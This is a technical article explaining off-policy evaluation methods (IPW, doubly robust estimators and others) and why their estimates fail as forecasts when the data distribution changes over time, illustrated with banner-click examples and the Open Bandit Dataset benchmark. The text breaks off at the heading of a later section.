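# Off-policy evaluation when the data distribution changes over time

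## What off-policy evaluation estimates

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a group of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records produced under a different rule. An online shop that chooses which jacket to show each visitor keeps such records, as does a hospital whose doctors decide which patients get a drug. Both can use OPE to estimate the results of a new rule before adopting it.

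*Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade's 2019 lecture notes for a University of Washington course, traces the basic reweighting method back at least to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. The guarantees of such methods apply to the period that the records cover. Whether an estimate also holds next month depends on how much the visitors, the products and people's tastes change by then. This is easy to overlook because the usual notation doesn't show it.

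### Contexts, actions and rewards

The standard model is the contextual bandit. On each round, the decision maker sees a context (whatever is known about the visitor or patient), picks an action from a finite list, and observes the reward for that action only. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that shows a visitor one ad and records whether they click on it, which doesn't reveal whether they would have clicked on a different ad. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fared on one treatment but not how they would have fared on the alternatives.

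A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. Write μ(a | x) for the logging policy, which chose the actions in the recorded data, and π(a | x) for the evaluation policy, the new one. (Some authors say "behavior policy" for the first and "target policy" for the second.) The environment consists of p(x), the mix of contexts, and of the rewards that actions bring, with q(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x. The policy value is then the average reward a policy earns:

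V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a)

In a contextual bandit, today's action has no effect on tomorrow's context. This is roughly true for banner ads but not for hospital patients, whose condition tomorrow depends on the drug they get today. Hospital studies therefore use a sequential version of the same methods.

### Why not just try the new policy?

Before a firm deploys a new search or recommendation system, it typically runs an online A/B test, a live comparison with the existing system, as *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) notes. But Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, point out that deploying a new policy takes time and money and may fail. A firm with forty candidate policies also can't give each of them a decent share of its traffic. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support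 tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes a cheaper first round that uses logs from finished A/B tests to rank the candidates before any of them goes live.

Hospitals have a stronger reason to evaluate a new treatment rule before using it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, cite safety and ethical concerns as reasons to work from past records. They learned a rule for giving loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, from 29,765 hospital stays between 2015 and 2018, and tested it on the records of 6,805 stays from 2019. In the cases where the rule departed meaningfully from what clinicians did, they estimated that following it would cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, although no doctor had treated anyone by the rule. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin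 Initiation in Septic Shock*, likewise used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study when doctors should start a second blood-pressure drug.

### A first week of clicks

Suppose a site has two banners, A and B. To keep things simple, all visitors are alike, so the context plays no part. Visitors click on A at a rate of 0.10 and on B at a rate of 0.20. The logging policy shows each banner half the time. The evaluation policy shows B 90% of the time and A the other 10%. Their values are:

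V(μ) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

V(π) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.19

The analyst knows neither click rate and has only the log of the first week. Suppose the log contains 10,000 visits, with 500 clicks from 5,000 visits that showed banner A and 1,000 clicks from 5,000 visits that showed banner B. (Real counts would vary around these round numbers.) The plain average is 1,500 clicks in 10,000 visits, or 0.15, which is the click rate of the policy that produced the log, not the one the analyst wants to evaluate.

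Inverse probability weighting (IPW, also called inverse propensity scoring) repairs the proportions. Each logged reward gets an importance weight, the evaluation policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it:

w(x, a) = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

IPW = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Visits with A get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and visits with B get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimated value of the target policy, which nobody ran, is (0.2 × 500 + 1.8 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 0.19.

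### Why IPW works, and where stationarity comes in

The proof that IPW is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs, takes two lines. Write p_log and q_log for the environment during the logged period. The expected value of one weighted reward is

(1) E[w r] = Σₓ p_log(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · q_log(x, a)

(2) = Σₓ p_log(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q_log(x, a) = V_log(π)

Line 1 spells out how the log came about: a context arrived, the logging policy picked an action, and a reward followed. In line 2 the two copies of μ cancel. What remains is the value of the evaluation policy in the logged environment. To say anything about a later period, the analyst needs one more line:

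(3) V_log(π) = V_later(π), if p_log = p_later and q_log = q_later

Line 3 uses stationarity, the assumption that contexts and rewards follow the same distributions throughout the log and afterwards. The first two lines concern only the period the log covers. Textbook proofs rarely show the third line, because they use one symbol for the distribution in both periods. Dudík and colleagues, for instance, write a single distribution D for contexts and rewards and assume at the outset that it does not change, so they don't need to write out the step from past to future.

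IPW doesn't require stationarity within the log, provided the analyst knows the logging probabilities. If tastes drifted between Monday and Sunday, the expected value of each weighted reward is the value of π at that moment, and the average of the weighted rewards estimates π's average value over the logged week only.

### Overlap

The cancellation in line 2 requires overlap (also called coverage or common support), which means that μ(a | x) must be above zero wherever π(a | x) is. If the site adds a banner C today, the log contains no clicks on C, and reweighting cannot produce any. Agarwal and Kakade show that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, a bias of order ε is in general unavoidable. Overlap often fails in practice. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori and Ushiku, 2026) lists new actions and deterministic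 logging policies, which always make the same choice in the same context, among the prevalent cases that existing methods cannot handle.

Even when overlap holds and the IPW estimate is unbiased, it can also be too noisy for a firm to act on. In the banner example, the variance formula in Agarwal and Kakade's notes gives a standard error of about 0.005. Running the new policy on 10,000 visitors would give about 0.004, so the estimate from the log is nearly as precise as a trial. If the logging policy showed B only 1% of the time, the weight on a B visit would rise to 90 and the standard error to about 0.04, as large as the gap between 0.15 and 0.19.

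Hospital data can have far less overlap between the logged and evaluated policies. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports a test set of 2,531 admissions with an effective sample size of 3.33, so the weighted data carried about as much information as three or four patients. Weighted importance sampling scored the learned dosing policy at −0.475 (confidence interval −3.197 to 1.222), below the clinicians' 0.283. A model-based method reversed the ranking, scoring the learned policy at 0.390 and the clinicians at −0.051. With so little overlap, agreement or disagreement between two methods is weak evidence about which policy is better.

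### Three alternatives to plain IPW

Self-normalised IPW divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds:

SNIPW = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights average 1 in expectation, but their average in a particular log usually differs from 1. Suppose that, by chance, 5,200 visits saw A and 4,800 saw B, with click rates unchanged. Plain IPW then gives 0.183, because the log has fewer heavily weighted visits than expected. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, 9,680, instead of the number of visits, and gives 0.189. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims) also shows that this estimate always stays within the range of the rewards. Plain IPW can fall outside that range. If ten visits all saw B and all ended in a click, it would give a click rate of 1.8. Self-normalising introduces a bias in finite logs, which vanishes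 as the log grows. In experiments reported in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), it reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made no real difference in others, and sometimes made the error slightly worse.

The direct method (DM) drops the weights. The analyst fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context, and averages its predictions under the evaluation policy:

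DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

With the correct click rates this gives 0.19 again. But if a badly chosen model predicts a click rate of 0.15 for B, the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.145. This is below the logging policy's 0.15, so the firm rejects the better policy. More data may not help, because a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, stays wrong however many points there are.

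The doubly robust estimator (DR) starts from the direct method and adds a weighted correction for the model's mistakes on the logged actions:

DR = DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

For the 5,000 visits with B, the bad model predicts 750 clicks, but there were 1,000. Multiplying the surplus of 250 by the weight of 1.8 and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.045. Adding this to 0.145 brings the estimate back to 0.19.

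Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of DR depends on the product of the errors in the reward model and the logging probabilities, so it disappears if either is correct. This is why the estimator is called doubly robust. They also tested the estimators on search-engine data from several days in July 2011, using each to estimate the value of the logging policy itself, which they knew. As a fraction of the true value, the estimates were 0.995 for IPW, 0.974 for DR and 1.213 for DM. DM had the largest error but by far the smallest spread between test sets, 0.010 against about 0.04 for the others, which is a good reason to distrust a narrow interval around a model's prediction.

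DR is robust only to those two errors. Its reward model and correction both come from the log, so if clicks on B stop the week after, DR has no more information about that change than IPW does.

### Policy mismatch and environment shift

A logged round has a probability made of three factors:

p(x) · μ(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

Importance weights replace the middle factor, μ, with π. This corrects the policy mismatch, the difference between the logging and evaluation policies, but leaves the other two factors as they were in the log. The weights therefore do not correct for environment shift, which is a change in either of those two factors.

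The two outer factors can change separately. In a context shift, only p(x) changes. For example, more of the visitors may be on phones, while phone users behave as before. In a reward shift, the same action in the same context earns a different average reward, as when regular visitors tire of banner B. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction but calls the two covariate shift and concept drift. Its example of concept drift is an advertiser whose customers change their behavior while the population stays largely the same.

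The distinction between context shift and reward shift is useful because an analyst can often measure and correct for a context shift. A site can observe the contexts of a new period by counting who visits, without running the new policy. A pure reward shift doesn't change the contexts, so it can't be detected from them. Wang and colleagues describe it as not identifiable and plan for a worst case instead. How a shift appears also depends on what the log records. If students and pensioners click at different rates and the log has no field for age, an influx of pensioners is a context shift that looks like a reward shift in the data.

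The term "covariate shift" can be confusing here because *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the context and the action together as covariates, so a change of policy alone counts as covariate shift. The paper still distinguishes a change of policy from a change in the context distribution, and notes that traditional OPE assumes the same context distribution in the log and in the target.

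### An answer about the past

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of ad placement on search pages, distinguishes two questions. A manager wants to know how the system will perform if the firm replaces one model with another. The logged data are instead used to estimate how the system would have performed if the firm had made the replacement while the data were being collected. To generalize from one trial to many, the paper assumes that outside influences, such as what users want and which ads are on offer, come from a fixed distribution. It acknowledges that this is not quite true, since users and advertisers both worry about their budgets as the end of the month approaches, and says the assumption should be kept "under constant scrutiny".

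Agarwal and Kakade also describe the estimate as what would have happened if the new policy had been in use when the data were collected. If the distribution is changing, the estimate may not support any causal claim about the future. They accept it as an accurate prediction only in a stationary setting. In the banner example, 0.19 is what the new policy would have earned in the first week. It is a forecast for the second week if and only if nothing relevant changes.

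Researchers disagree about how often that condition holds. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, grant that an offline evaluator is usually "only useful when the future behaves like the past", but call the assumption reasonable for medical treatments and internet advertising. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, call it often unrealistic, citing music listeners whose preferences differ between weekdays and weekends and from season to season. Both can be right about their own cases, since the assumption is more likely to hold for a log from last week than for one from last winter.

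The "nonstationary policy" in the title of the 2012 paper is one that learns as it runs, choosing each action based on earlier rewards. A news recommender of this kind shows many unfamiliar articles at first and fewer once it has data on what readers like. Such policies are hard to evaluate even when the readers and their tastes stay fixed. Agarwal and Kakade describe an algorithm that always plays the good action if the first visitor is of one type and always plays the bad action otherwise. Its true average reward is 0.5, but a single log will give an estimate of either 1 or 0. In the notation above, π changes from round to round while p and q stay fixed. The paper therefore does not address environment shift, in which p and q change while π stays fixed.

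## How a changing environment makes the estimates wrong

An off-policy estimate can fail as a forecast for two reasons. The log may give a poor estimate of what the policy would have earned at the time, and the policy's true value may have changed since then. If V̂ is the estimate, its error as a forecast is

V̂ − V_later(π) = [V̂ − V_log(π)] + [V_log(π) − V_later(π)]

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the shift error. The equation holds for any estimator because it only subtracts V_log(π) and adds it back.

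More visits from the same week, better overlap, self-normalised weights and a well-fitted reward model can all reduce the estimation error, but not the shift error, which doesn't depend on V̂. A live trial has the same limitation. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* that even when the data come from the policy under evaluation, its average past result may be a poor guide to its future results.

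### The second week

Suppose that at the start of the second week the click rate of banner B falls from 0.20 to 0.08, perhaps because regular visitors have tired of it, while A stays at 0.10. The two policies are now worth

V_later(μ) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.09

V_later(π) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.082

The estimate for the new policy from the first week's log was 0.19, which is too high by 0.108. On 10,000 visits, the firm expects 1,900 clicks and gets about 820. The old policy would have produced about 900.

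The standard error of the estimate was about 0.005. A million visits in the first week instead of 10,000 would have reduced it to about 0.0005, but the forecast would still have missed by 0.108. The badly chosen reward model from the previous section gave an estimate of 0.145 for the new policy, which is closer to 0.082 than the correct 0.19 is. It came closer only because its error happened to be in the same direction as the change.

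Keeping the old policy running and adding the new weeks to the log does not help much either. After two weeks, IPW on the pooled data gives about 0.136 for the new policy, the average of 0.19 and 0.082, against 0.12 for the old one, so the firm would still pick the wrong policy for week three. If click rates stay the same, the pooled estimates favour the new policy through week five and tie at 0.10 after week six, because five weeks of a 0.008 disadvantage cancel one week of a 0.04 advantage.

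### Changes that leave the ranking alone

A large shift error doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Suppose instead that the second week is a holiday week and visitors click more on everything, which raises both click rates by 0.05. Then the old policy earns 0.20 and the new one 0.24. The forecast of 0.19 is again wrong, but the new policy is still ahead by 0.04, as in the first week.

To see why, write out the shift error when only the rewards change:

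V_log(π) − V_later(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [q_log(x, a) − q_later(x, a)]

If the bracket is the same for every action in a given context, it factors out of the inner sum, and the remaining probabilities π(a | x) add up to 1. The shift error is then the same for every policy and cancels when two policies are compared. If only B changes, each policy's value changes in proportion to how often it shows B. The drop of 0.12 lowers the new policy's value by 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108 and the old policy's by 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, which turns the new policy's lead of 0.04 into a deficit of 0.008.

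Changes that scale all click rates by the same factor preserve the ranking of the policies but change the gap between them. If both rates halve, the new policy still has the higher rate, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02, which may no longer cover the cost of switching. A context shift can also change the gap if the new policy's advantage is larger for some visitors than for others.

Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, present a learning method that splits the reward into a baseline and the effect of an action. Their example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests going for a walk up to five times a day. The baseline is what happens if the app sends nothing, and it may change abruptly and in any way, since the best action "depends in no way" on it. The effect of a suggestion has to follow a fixed rule. The researchers consider this plausible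 for mobile health, but they warn that too many prompts may desensitize users, which would change the effect itself.

So a firm that only wants to choose between two policies can tolerate some changes that would ruin a revenue forecast. But it has to estimate both policies over the same period. In the holiday example, an analyst who compares the new policy's estimate from the first week, 0.19, with the old policy's observed click rate in the second, 0.20, will reject the better policy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a confidence interval directly for the difference between two policies from one log, which avoids the extra width that comes from combining two separate intervals. The interval still describes the logged period, and it doesn't reveal a change that affects only B.

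### Slow drift and the k(t − 1)/2 bound

B's click rate fell overnight, but tastes often change a little at a time. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, worked out how much harm this can do to IPW. They number the interactions in the log from 1 to t and write Vᵢ for the evaluation policy's value at interaction i. Their assumption is that the value moves by at most k from one interaction to the next, so that

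|Vᵢ − Vⱼ| ≤ k |i − j|

The target is Vₜ, the policy's value at the end of the log. As the previous section showed, each weighted reward has the right expected value for its own moment, so the expected IPW estimate is the average of V₁ to Vₜ. The bias is therefore

bias = (1/t) Σᵢ Vᵢ − Vₜ = (1/t) Σᵢ (Vᵢ − Vₜ)

The oldest interaction lies t − 1 steps back and can differ from Vₜ by at most k(t − 1), the next oldest by k(t − 2), and so on down to zero. These distances add up to k · t(t − 1)/2, and dividing by t gives

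|bias| ≤ k(t − 1)/2

If k = 0.000001 and t = 100,000, the bound is 0.05. A policy whose value starts at 0.19 and falls by 0.000001 with every visit reaches this bound. Its value is about 0.09 by the end of the log, but IPW estimates the average over the log, which is about 0.14.

With this k, the table compares the bound with the standard error that the first week's click rates would give.

| Visits in the log | Largest possible bias | Standard error |
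|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In a short log, chance variation causes more error than drift does. At 10,000 visits the two are about equal, and beyond that a longer log can make the estimate worse. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) describe the same trade-off for learning in general in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. If a method uses the r most recent observations, its statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, while its drift error can grow in proportion to r. An analyst can usually bound the statistical error, but Mazzetto and Upfal write that estimating the drift is "often impossible", since their setting has only one observation at each moment.

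Jagerman and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the bias of standard estimators grows with time, although they describe the bias itself as growing. If the value rises and falls, the errors partly cancel and the bias may stay small. The bound also depends more on how much time the log covers than on how many rows it has. The most that the value can move between the first and last interaction is k(t − 1), and the bound is half of that. A site that gets ten times the visitors in the same week has ten times the t, but its visitors' tastes change only a tenth as much between visits, so the bound stays about the same.

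Vₜ is the value now, so a forecast for h interactions later can be off by a further kh. The assumption also rules out jumps. To allow for the overnight fall from 0.19 to 0.082, k would have to be at least 0.108. The bound for 10,000 visits would then be about 540, which is uninformative because the value lies between 0 and 1. Jagerman and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to recommendation systems, where behaviour tends to change slowly, and they use it to design estimators that favour recent data.

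Slow change can be harmful, and a fall of one millionth per visit is easy to miss on any given day. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) calls the belief that slow change is harmless a popular misconception. In its experiments, slow changes could be more "deceptive" than fast ones and could make methods that ignore change more likely to deploy an unsafe policy.

### Why confidence intervals don't help

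In the banner example, a 95% confidence interval from the first week runs from about 0.18 to 0.20. With a million visits, it runs from 0.189 to 0.191. Neither interval contains 0.082, and the one from the larger log is more misleading because a reader will take its narrowness for certainty about next week. Both intervals are fine as descriptions of the first week, but their width reflects only estimation error, which comes from chance variation in the log.

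Even an interval designed for changing data can exclude the policy's current value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid at every sample size at once, so an analyst can check them daily and stop at any point. One version assumes that the policy's value is constant. In a simulation with an abrupt change at round 1,000, it fails to contain the true running average after the change. Another version remains valid however the value changes, provided the changes don't depend on the logged actions. But it covers the average policy value "thus far", and its width can shrink to zero around that average as data accumulate. After six weeks of banners, it would be narrowing around 0.10, while the new policy's current value is 0.082.

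The appendix to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* says that a practitioner whose environment is changing may have to choose between older methods, which provide intervals but assume stationarity, and the paper's own forecasting method, which allows for change but gives only a single number. It says that using the forecasting method as it stands would be "irresponsible" in safety-critical settings.

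### The direct method and double robustness

The direct method's reward model is fitted to how people responded while the log was being collected. With the first week's data, it predicts a click rate of 0.20 for B. The analyst can account for a change in who visits by applying the model to the second week's visitors, but the predictions are out of date if the same visitors now respond differently.

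Giving the model the date as an input doesn't make its predictions reliable, because it has to predict outcomes for dates outside the data. A linear model will continue the latest trend, while a decision tree will repeat what it learned about the last days of the log. An evaluator can't tell from the log which prediction is right for next month.

Double robustness does not protect against changes in the environment. The correction in DR compares the model's predictions with logged rewards, so it pulls the estimate towards the policy's past value even when the model is right about the future.

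Suppose an analyst knows that B's click rate will fall to 0.08 and builds this into the reward model. The direct method then gives 0.082, which is correct for the second week. DR then compares the model's predictions with the first week's log. For the 5,000 visits that saw B, the model predicts 400 clicks, but there were 1,000. The surplus of 600, multiplied by the weight of 1.8 and divided by 10,000, is 0.108. DR adds this to 0.082 and returns 0.19, which is the correct value for the first week.

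A DR-style estimator can avoid this if its reward model makes separate predictions for the logged dates and the target date. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the bias of their DR-based estimator is the average change in expected reward between the logged dates it uses and the target date, minus the change that the reward model predicts. The model can therefore be wrong about B's click rate on both dates without causing bias, as long as it is right about the difference. A model that ignores time predicts no change, so the whole change becomes bias. In simulations with one year of logs, targets in the following year, and log sizes from 500 to 4,000 rounds, IPW and ordinary DR had the largest bias of the methods they compared.

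### Two futures, one log

No estimator, however clever, can do without assumptions about the future. Consider two worlds that are identical during the first week. In one, B's click rate stays at 0.20 and the new policy earns 0.19 in the second week. In the other, the rate falls to 0.08 and the policy earns 0.082. Both worlds produce any given first-week log with the same probability, so a method that uses only the log must behave the same way in both.

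Whatever number v it returns, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least the distance between them:

|v − 0.19| + |v − 0.082| ≥ 0.108

The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.054 in at least one of the two worlds, however many visits the log contains. If later click rates can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the policy's value, and the only interval certain to contain it runs from 0 to 1. An analyst who thinks one world is nine times as likely as the other can forecast a weighted average, but that ratio comes from outside the log.

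The same reasoning applies beyond off-policy evaluation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that if two target problems agree on everything in the source data but differ elsewhere, no method that learns only from the source can guarantee a low error on both. It also describes a recent way to reduce the problem, in which the learner sees unlabelled data from the target and may decline to make a prediction. This would not help with the banners, because the second week's visitors look just like the first week's. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) also starts from the point that success depends on similarities between the source and target distributions, and studies which assumptions about their relationship are needed.

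A forecast therefore requires some link between past and future. Stationarity is the simplest one, and the limit k on how fast a value can change is a weaker one. Chandak and colleagues propose another, which they call higher-order stationarity. Under this assumption, the environment may change, but the way it changes stays fixed, so if we know which policy is running, a policy's recent performance is enough to predict the distribution of its next performance.

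They include that last condition because actions can themselves cause the change. In their toy example, a robot earns 10 for running and 8 for walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. A log in which the robot mostly runs will show the reward for walking falling, although it wouldn't have fallen if the robot had walked. The banners may have the same problem. If people tire of B because they keep seeing it, a policy that shows it 90% of the time will tire them faster than one that shows it half the time. Then even a fresh log from the second week, with B at 0.08, would give too high an estimate for the new policy.

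Higher-order stationarity can also fail. The appendix gives the example of a motor that degrades with no visible effect on performance until it breaks, so its record up to then looks the same as a sound motor's.

### A bound with a term for the shift

Once an analyst does assume something about the size of the change, theory can show how it enters the error. Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, do this for the sequential setting. Their method estimates from the log how likely each next state (a patient's condition tomorrow, for example) is, given the current state, action and context, and then calculates the policy's value from these transition probabilities. When the transitions later change, their bound on the expected error has the form

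2√2 · β/(1 − β)² · ‖r‖ · (estimation term + h + ‖ν − ν*‖)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to one now, and ‖r‖ is the largest absolute expected reward. The estimation term measures how well the best available model fits the logged transitions, plus a penalty for the model's complexity that shrinks as the log grows. The other two terms measure the shift. In the first, h is the squared Hellinger distance between the logged and later transition probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The last term is the distance between ν and ν*, the long-run distributions that the old and new transitions lead to. Neither h nor ‖ν − ν*‖ depends on the sample size, so both remain even with unlimited data.

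The factor in front reflects how errors build up when each step depends on the one before. At β = 0.9, β/(1 − β)² is 90, and at β = 0.99 it is 9,900. The printed bound appears to use the squared Hellinger distance by mistake, since the standard argument that yields the constant 2√2 gives the distance itself. Correcting this would put the bracket under a square root, which would give small shifts more weight, but the shift terms would still not shrink with more data.

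The result assumes the same distribution of contexts in both periods, so it covers a change in how patients respond to treatment but not a change in which patients arrive. It also assumes the same policy in both periods, so the extra terms don't come from policy mismatch. To compute the bound, an analyst has to get the size of the shift from another source, because h depends on the later transition probabilities, which the log doesn't contain.

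## The Open Bandit test of predicting a later period

To measure the shift error in practice, an analyst needs a log from one policy and a record of how a different policy performed afterwards. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-scale Open Dataset for Bandit Algorithms*, published such data from ZOZOTOWN, the largest fashion shopping site in Japan. The Open Bandit Dataset has about 26.7 million records, each giving the item the site recommended, the probability of that recommendation, and whether the visitor clicked. To its creators' knowledge, it was the first public dataset of this kind with logs from more than one policy.

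### Two policies in the same week

The records come from a seven-day experiment in late November 2019. It covered three "campaigns", which recommended items from a general list ("ALL"), a men's list and a women's list. Each time the site showed recommendations, it randomly picked one of two policies to fill three slots on the page.

The Random policy gives every item the same chance of being shown. The other policy, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, counts clicks and non-clicks for each item. For every visitor, it draws a plausible click rate for each item from a probability distribution based on those counts, then shows the three items with the highest draws. These are usually popular items, but an item with a short record sometimes gets a high draw and is shown again.

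Thompson sampling normally changes as it learns, but Saito, Aihara and colleagues treat it as a fixed policy in *Large-scale Open Dataset, Pipeline, and Benchmark for Off-Policy Evaluation*, a 2020 workshop paper on the same data. They explain that ZOZOTOWN had trained it for over a month before the experiment and that it had settled down by then. They calculated its logging probabilities by simulating the draws many times.

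| Campaign | Items | Records, Random | Click rate, Random | Records, Thompson | Click rate, Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 80 | 1,374,327 | 0.35% | 12,168,084 | 0.50% |
| Men's | 34 | 452,949 | 0.51% | 4,077,727 | 0.67% |
| Women's | 46 | 864,585 | 0.48% | 7,765,497 | 0.64% |

The Random policy got about a tenth of the traffic. Thompson sampling's click rate was 43% higher than Random's in the ALL campaign and about a third higher in the other two.

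Because the site chose between the policies at random, both ran on the same days, with the same items and the same kinds of visitors. An analyst can use the Random log to estimate the reward Thompson sampling would have received, then compare the estimate with its actual reward. The Thompson sampling log can be used to evaluate Random in the same way.

Neither policy uses information about the visitor, so each policy's value is the average of the items' click rates, weighted by how often the policy shows each item. A change in the mix of visitors during the week (a context shift) or in the same visitors' tastes (a reward shift) would affect this experiment in the same way, by raising or lowering some items' average click rates. The test can therefore detect the result of an environment shift but can't separate the two kinds.

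The researchers also assume that a click on an item depends only on the item and its slot, not on the two items beside it. They acknowledge that this may be false. If it is, estimates will be inaccurate even when the log and the benchmark cover the same days.

### The protocol

The same-period test, which the researchers call "in-sample", estimates a policy's click rate from the other policy's log for the whole week and compares it with the policy's own average for the whole week. The later-period test ("out-sample") cuts both logs at the same point in time. It makes the estimate from the first part of one log and compares it with the average click rate in the last part of the other. In both tests the measure is

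relative error = |V̂(π) − V_on(π)| / V_on(π)

Here V̂(π) is the off-policy estimate and V_on(π) is the on-policy estimate, the click rate observed while π was running. If the estimate for Thompson sampling is 0.45% and its observed rate is 0.50%, the relative error is 10%. An estimate of 0.55% would also have a relative error of 10%, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

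The same-period test measures only the estimation error in the previous section's equation. The later-period test also measures shift error, but it has less data on each side of the cut.

To see how much the errors vary, the researchers repeated each calculation on 30 bootstrap samples, drawing records from the log at random with replacement. They report the mean and standard deviation of the 30 errors. They resampled only the log used for the estimate, so the benchmark stayed the same.

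The paper gives neither a date for the cut, t̃, nor the fraction of the log at which it falls. The printed sample of the data also omits the day, with timestamps that read "2019-11-xx". But the experiment lasted a week, so the "future" in this test is at most a few days away.

The February 2021 version of the paper has the fullest results. It compares 18 settings of eight estimators. Four of these are IPW, self-normalised IPW, the direct method (DM) and the doubly robust estimator (DR). The other four are variants of DR:

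- Self-normalised DR divides the correction term by the average importance weight.
- Switch-DR leaves out the correction for any record whose weight exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 0 it is the direct method, and at a high enough τ it is DR.
- DR with shrinkage, which later versions call DRos, replaces each weight w with λw/(w² + λ). At λ = 100, a weight of 1 hardly changes, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 becomes about 1.
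- MRDR ("more robust doubly robust") fits the reward model so as to make the variance of DR small, instead of making the predictions as accurate as possible.

The test includes Switch-DR and DR with shrinkage, each at six values of τ or λ, from 5 to 1,000. The reward model is a logistic regression trained on 30% of the log, and the estimate uses the other 70%.

### Results in the ALL campaign

The table gives the mean relative error for half of the settings, in per cent.

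| Estimator | Random log, Thompson target: same period | Later period | Thompson log, Random target: same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 5.1 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Self-normalised IPW | 5.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 13.4 |
| MRDR | 5.5 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| DR | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| Switch-DR, τ = 500 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Switch-DR, τ = 100 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Switch-DR, τ = 10 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
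| DR with shrinkage, λ = 100 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| DM | 23.4 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 29.4 |

IPW's error nearly doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other. Where it nearly doubled, it rose by 4 points, which is about as large as the standard deviations over the 30 repeats (3.4 points for the same period and 4.1 for the later one).

Saito and colleagues write that the estimators' performance drops "significantly in almost all situations" when predicting future data. They conclude that current methods may fail to evaluate a new policy in a future environment because these methods implicitly assume stationarity.

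Their table supports this only when the log came from Random, where all 18 settings had a larger error in the later period. When the log came from Thompson sampling, the error rose in 7 settings and fell in 11. The direct method's error fell from 34.5% to 29.4%, and the error of Switch-DR with a threshold of 100 fell from 5.9% to 1.3%, the smallest in the table.

The count of 18 out of 18 also overstates the evidence. The Random policy shows each of the 80 items with probability 1/80, so no importance weight can exceed 80, and the results show that none exceeded 50. Switch-DR with a threshold of 50 or more is therefore identical to DR, so five of the 18 rows contain the same numbers. The remaining rows share one log and one benchmark, so they are likely to get better or worse together if the benchmark changes.

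The weights are much larger in the other direction, because Thompson sampling rarely shows unpopular items, while Random would show them as often as any others. Even at a threshold of 1,000, Switch-DR gave a different result from DR, so at least one logged item had a weight above 1,000. Thompson sampling must have shown that item with a probability below 1 in 80,000.

### The men's and women's campaigns

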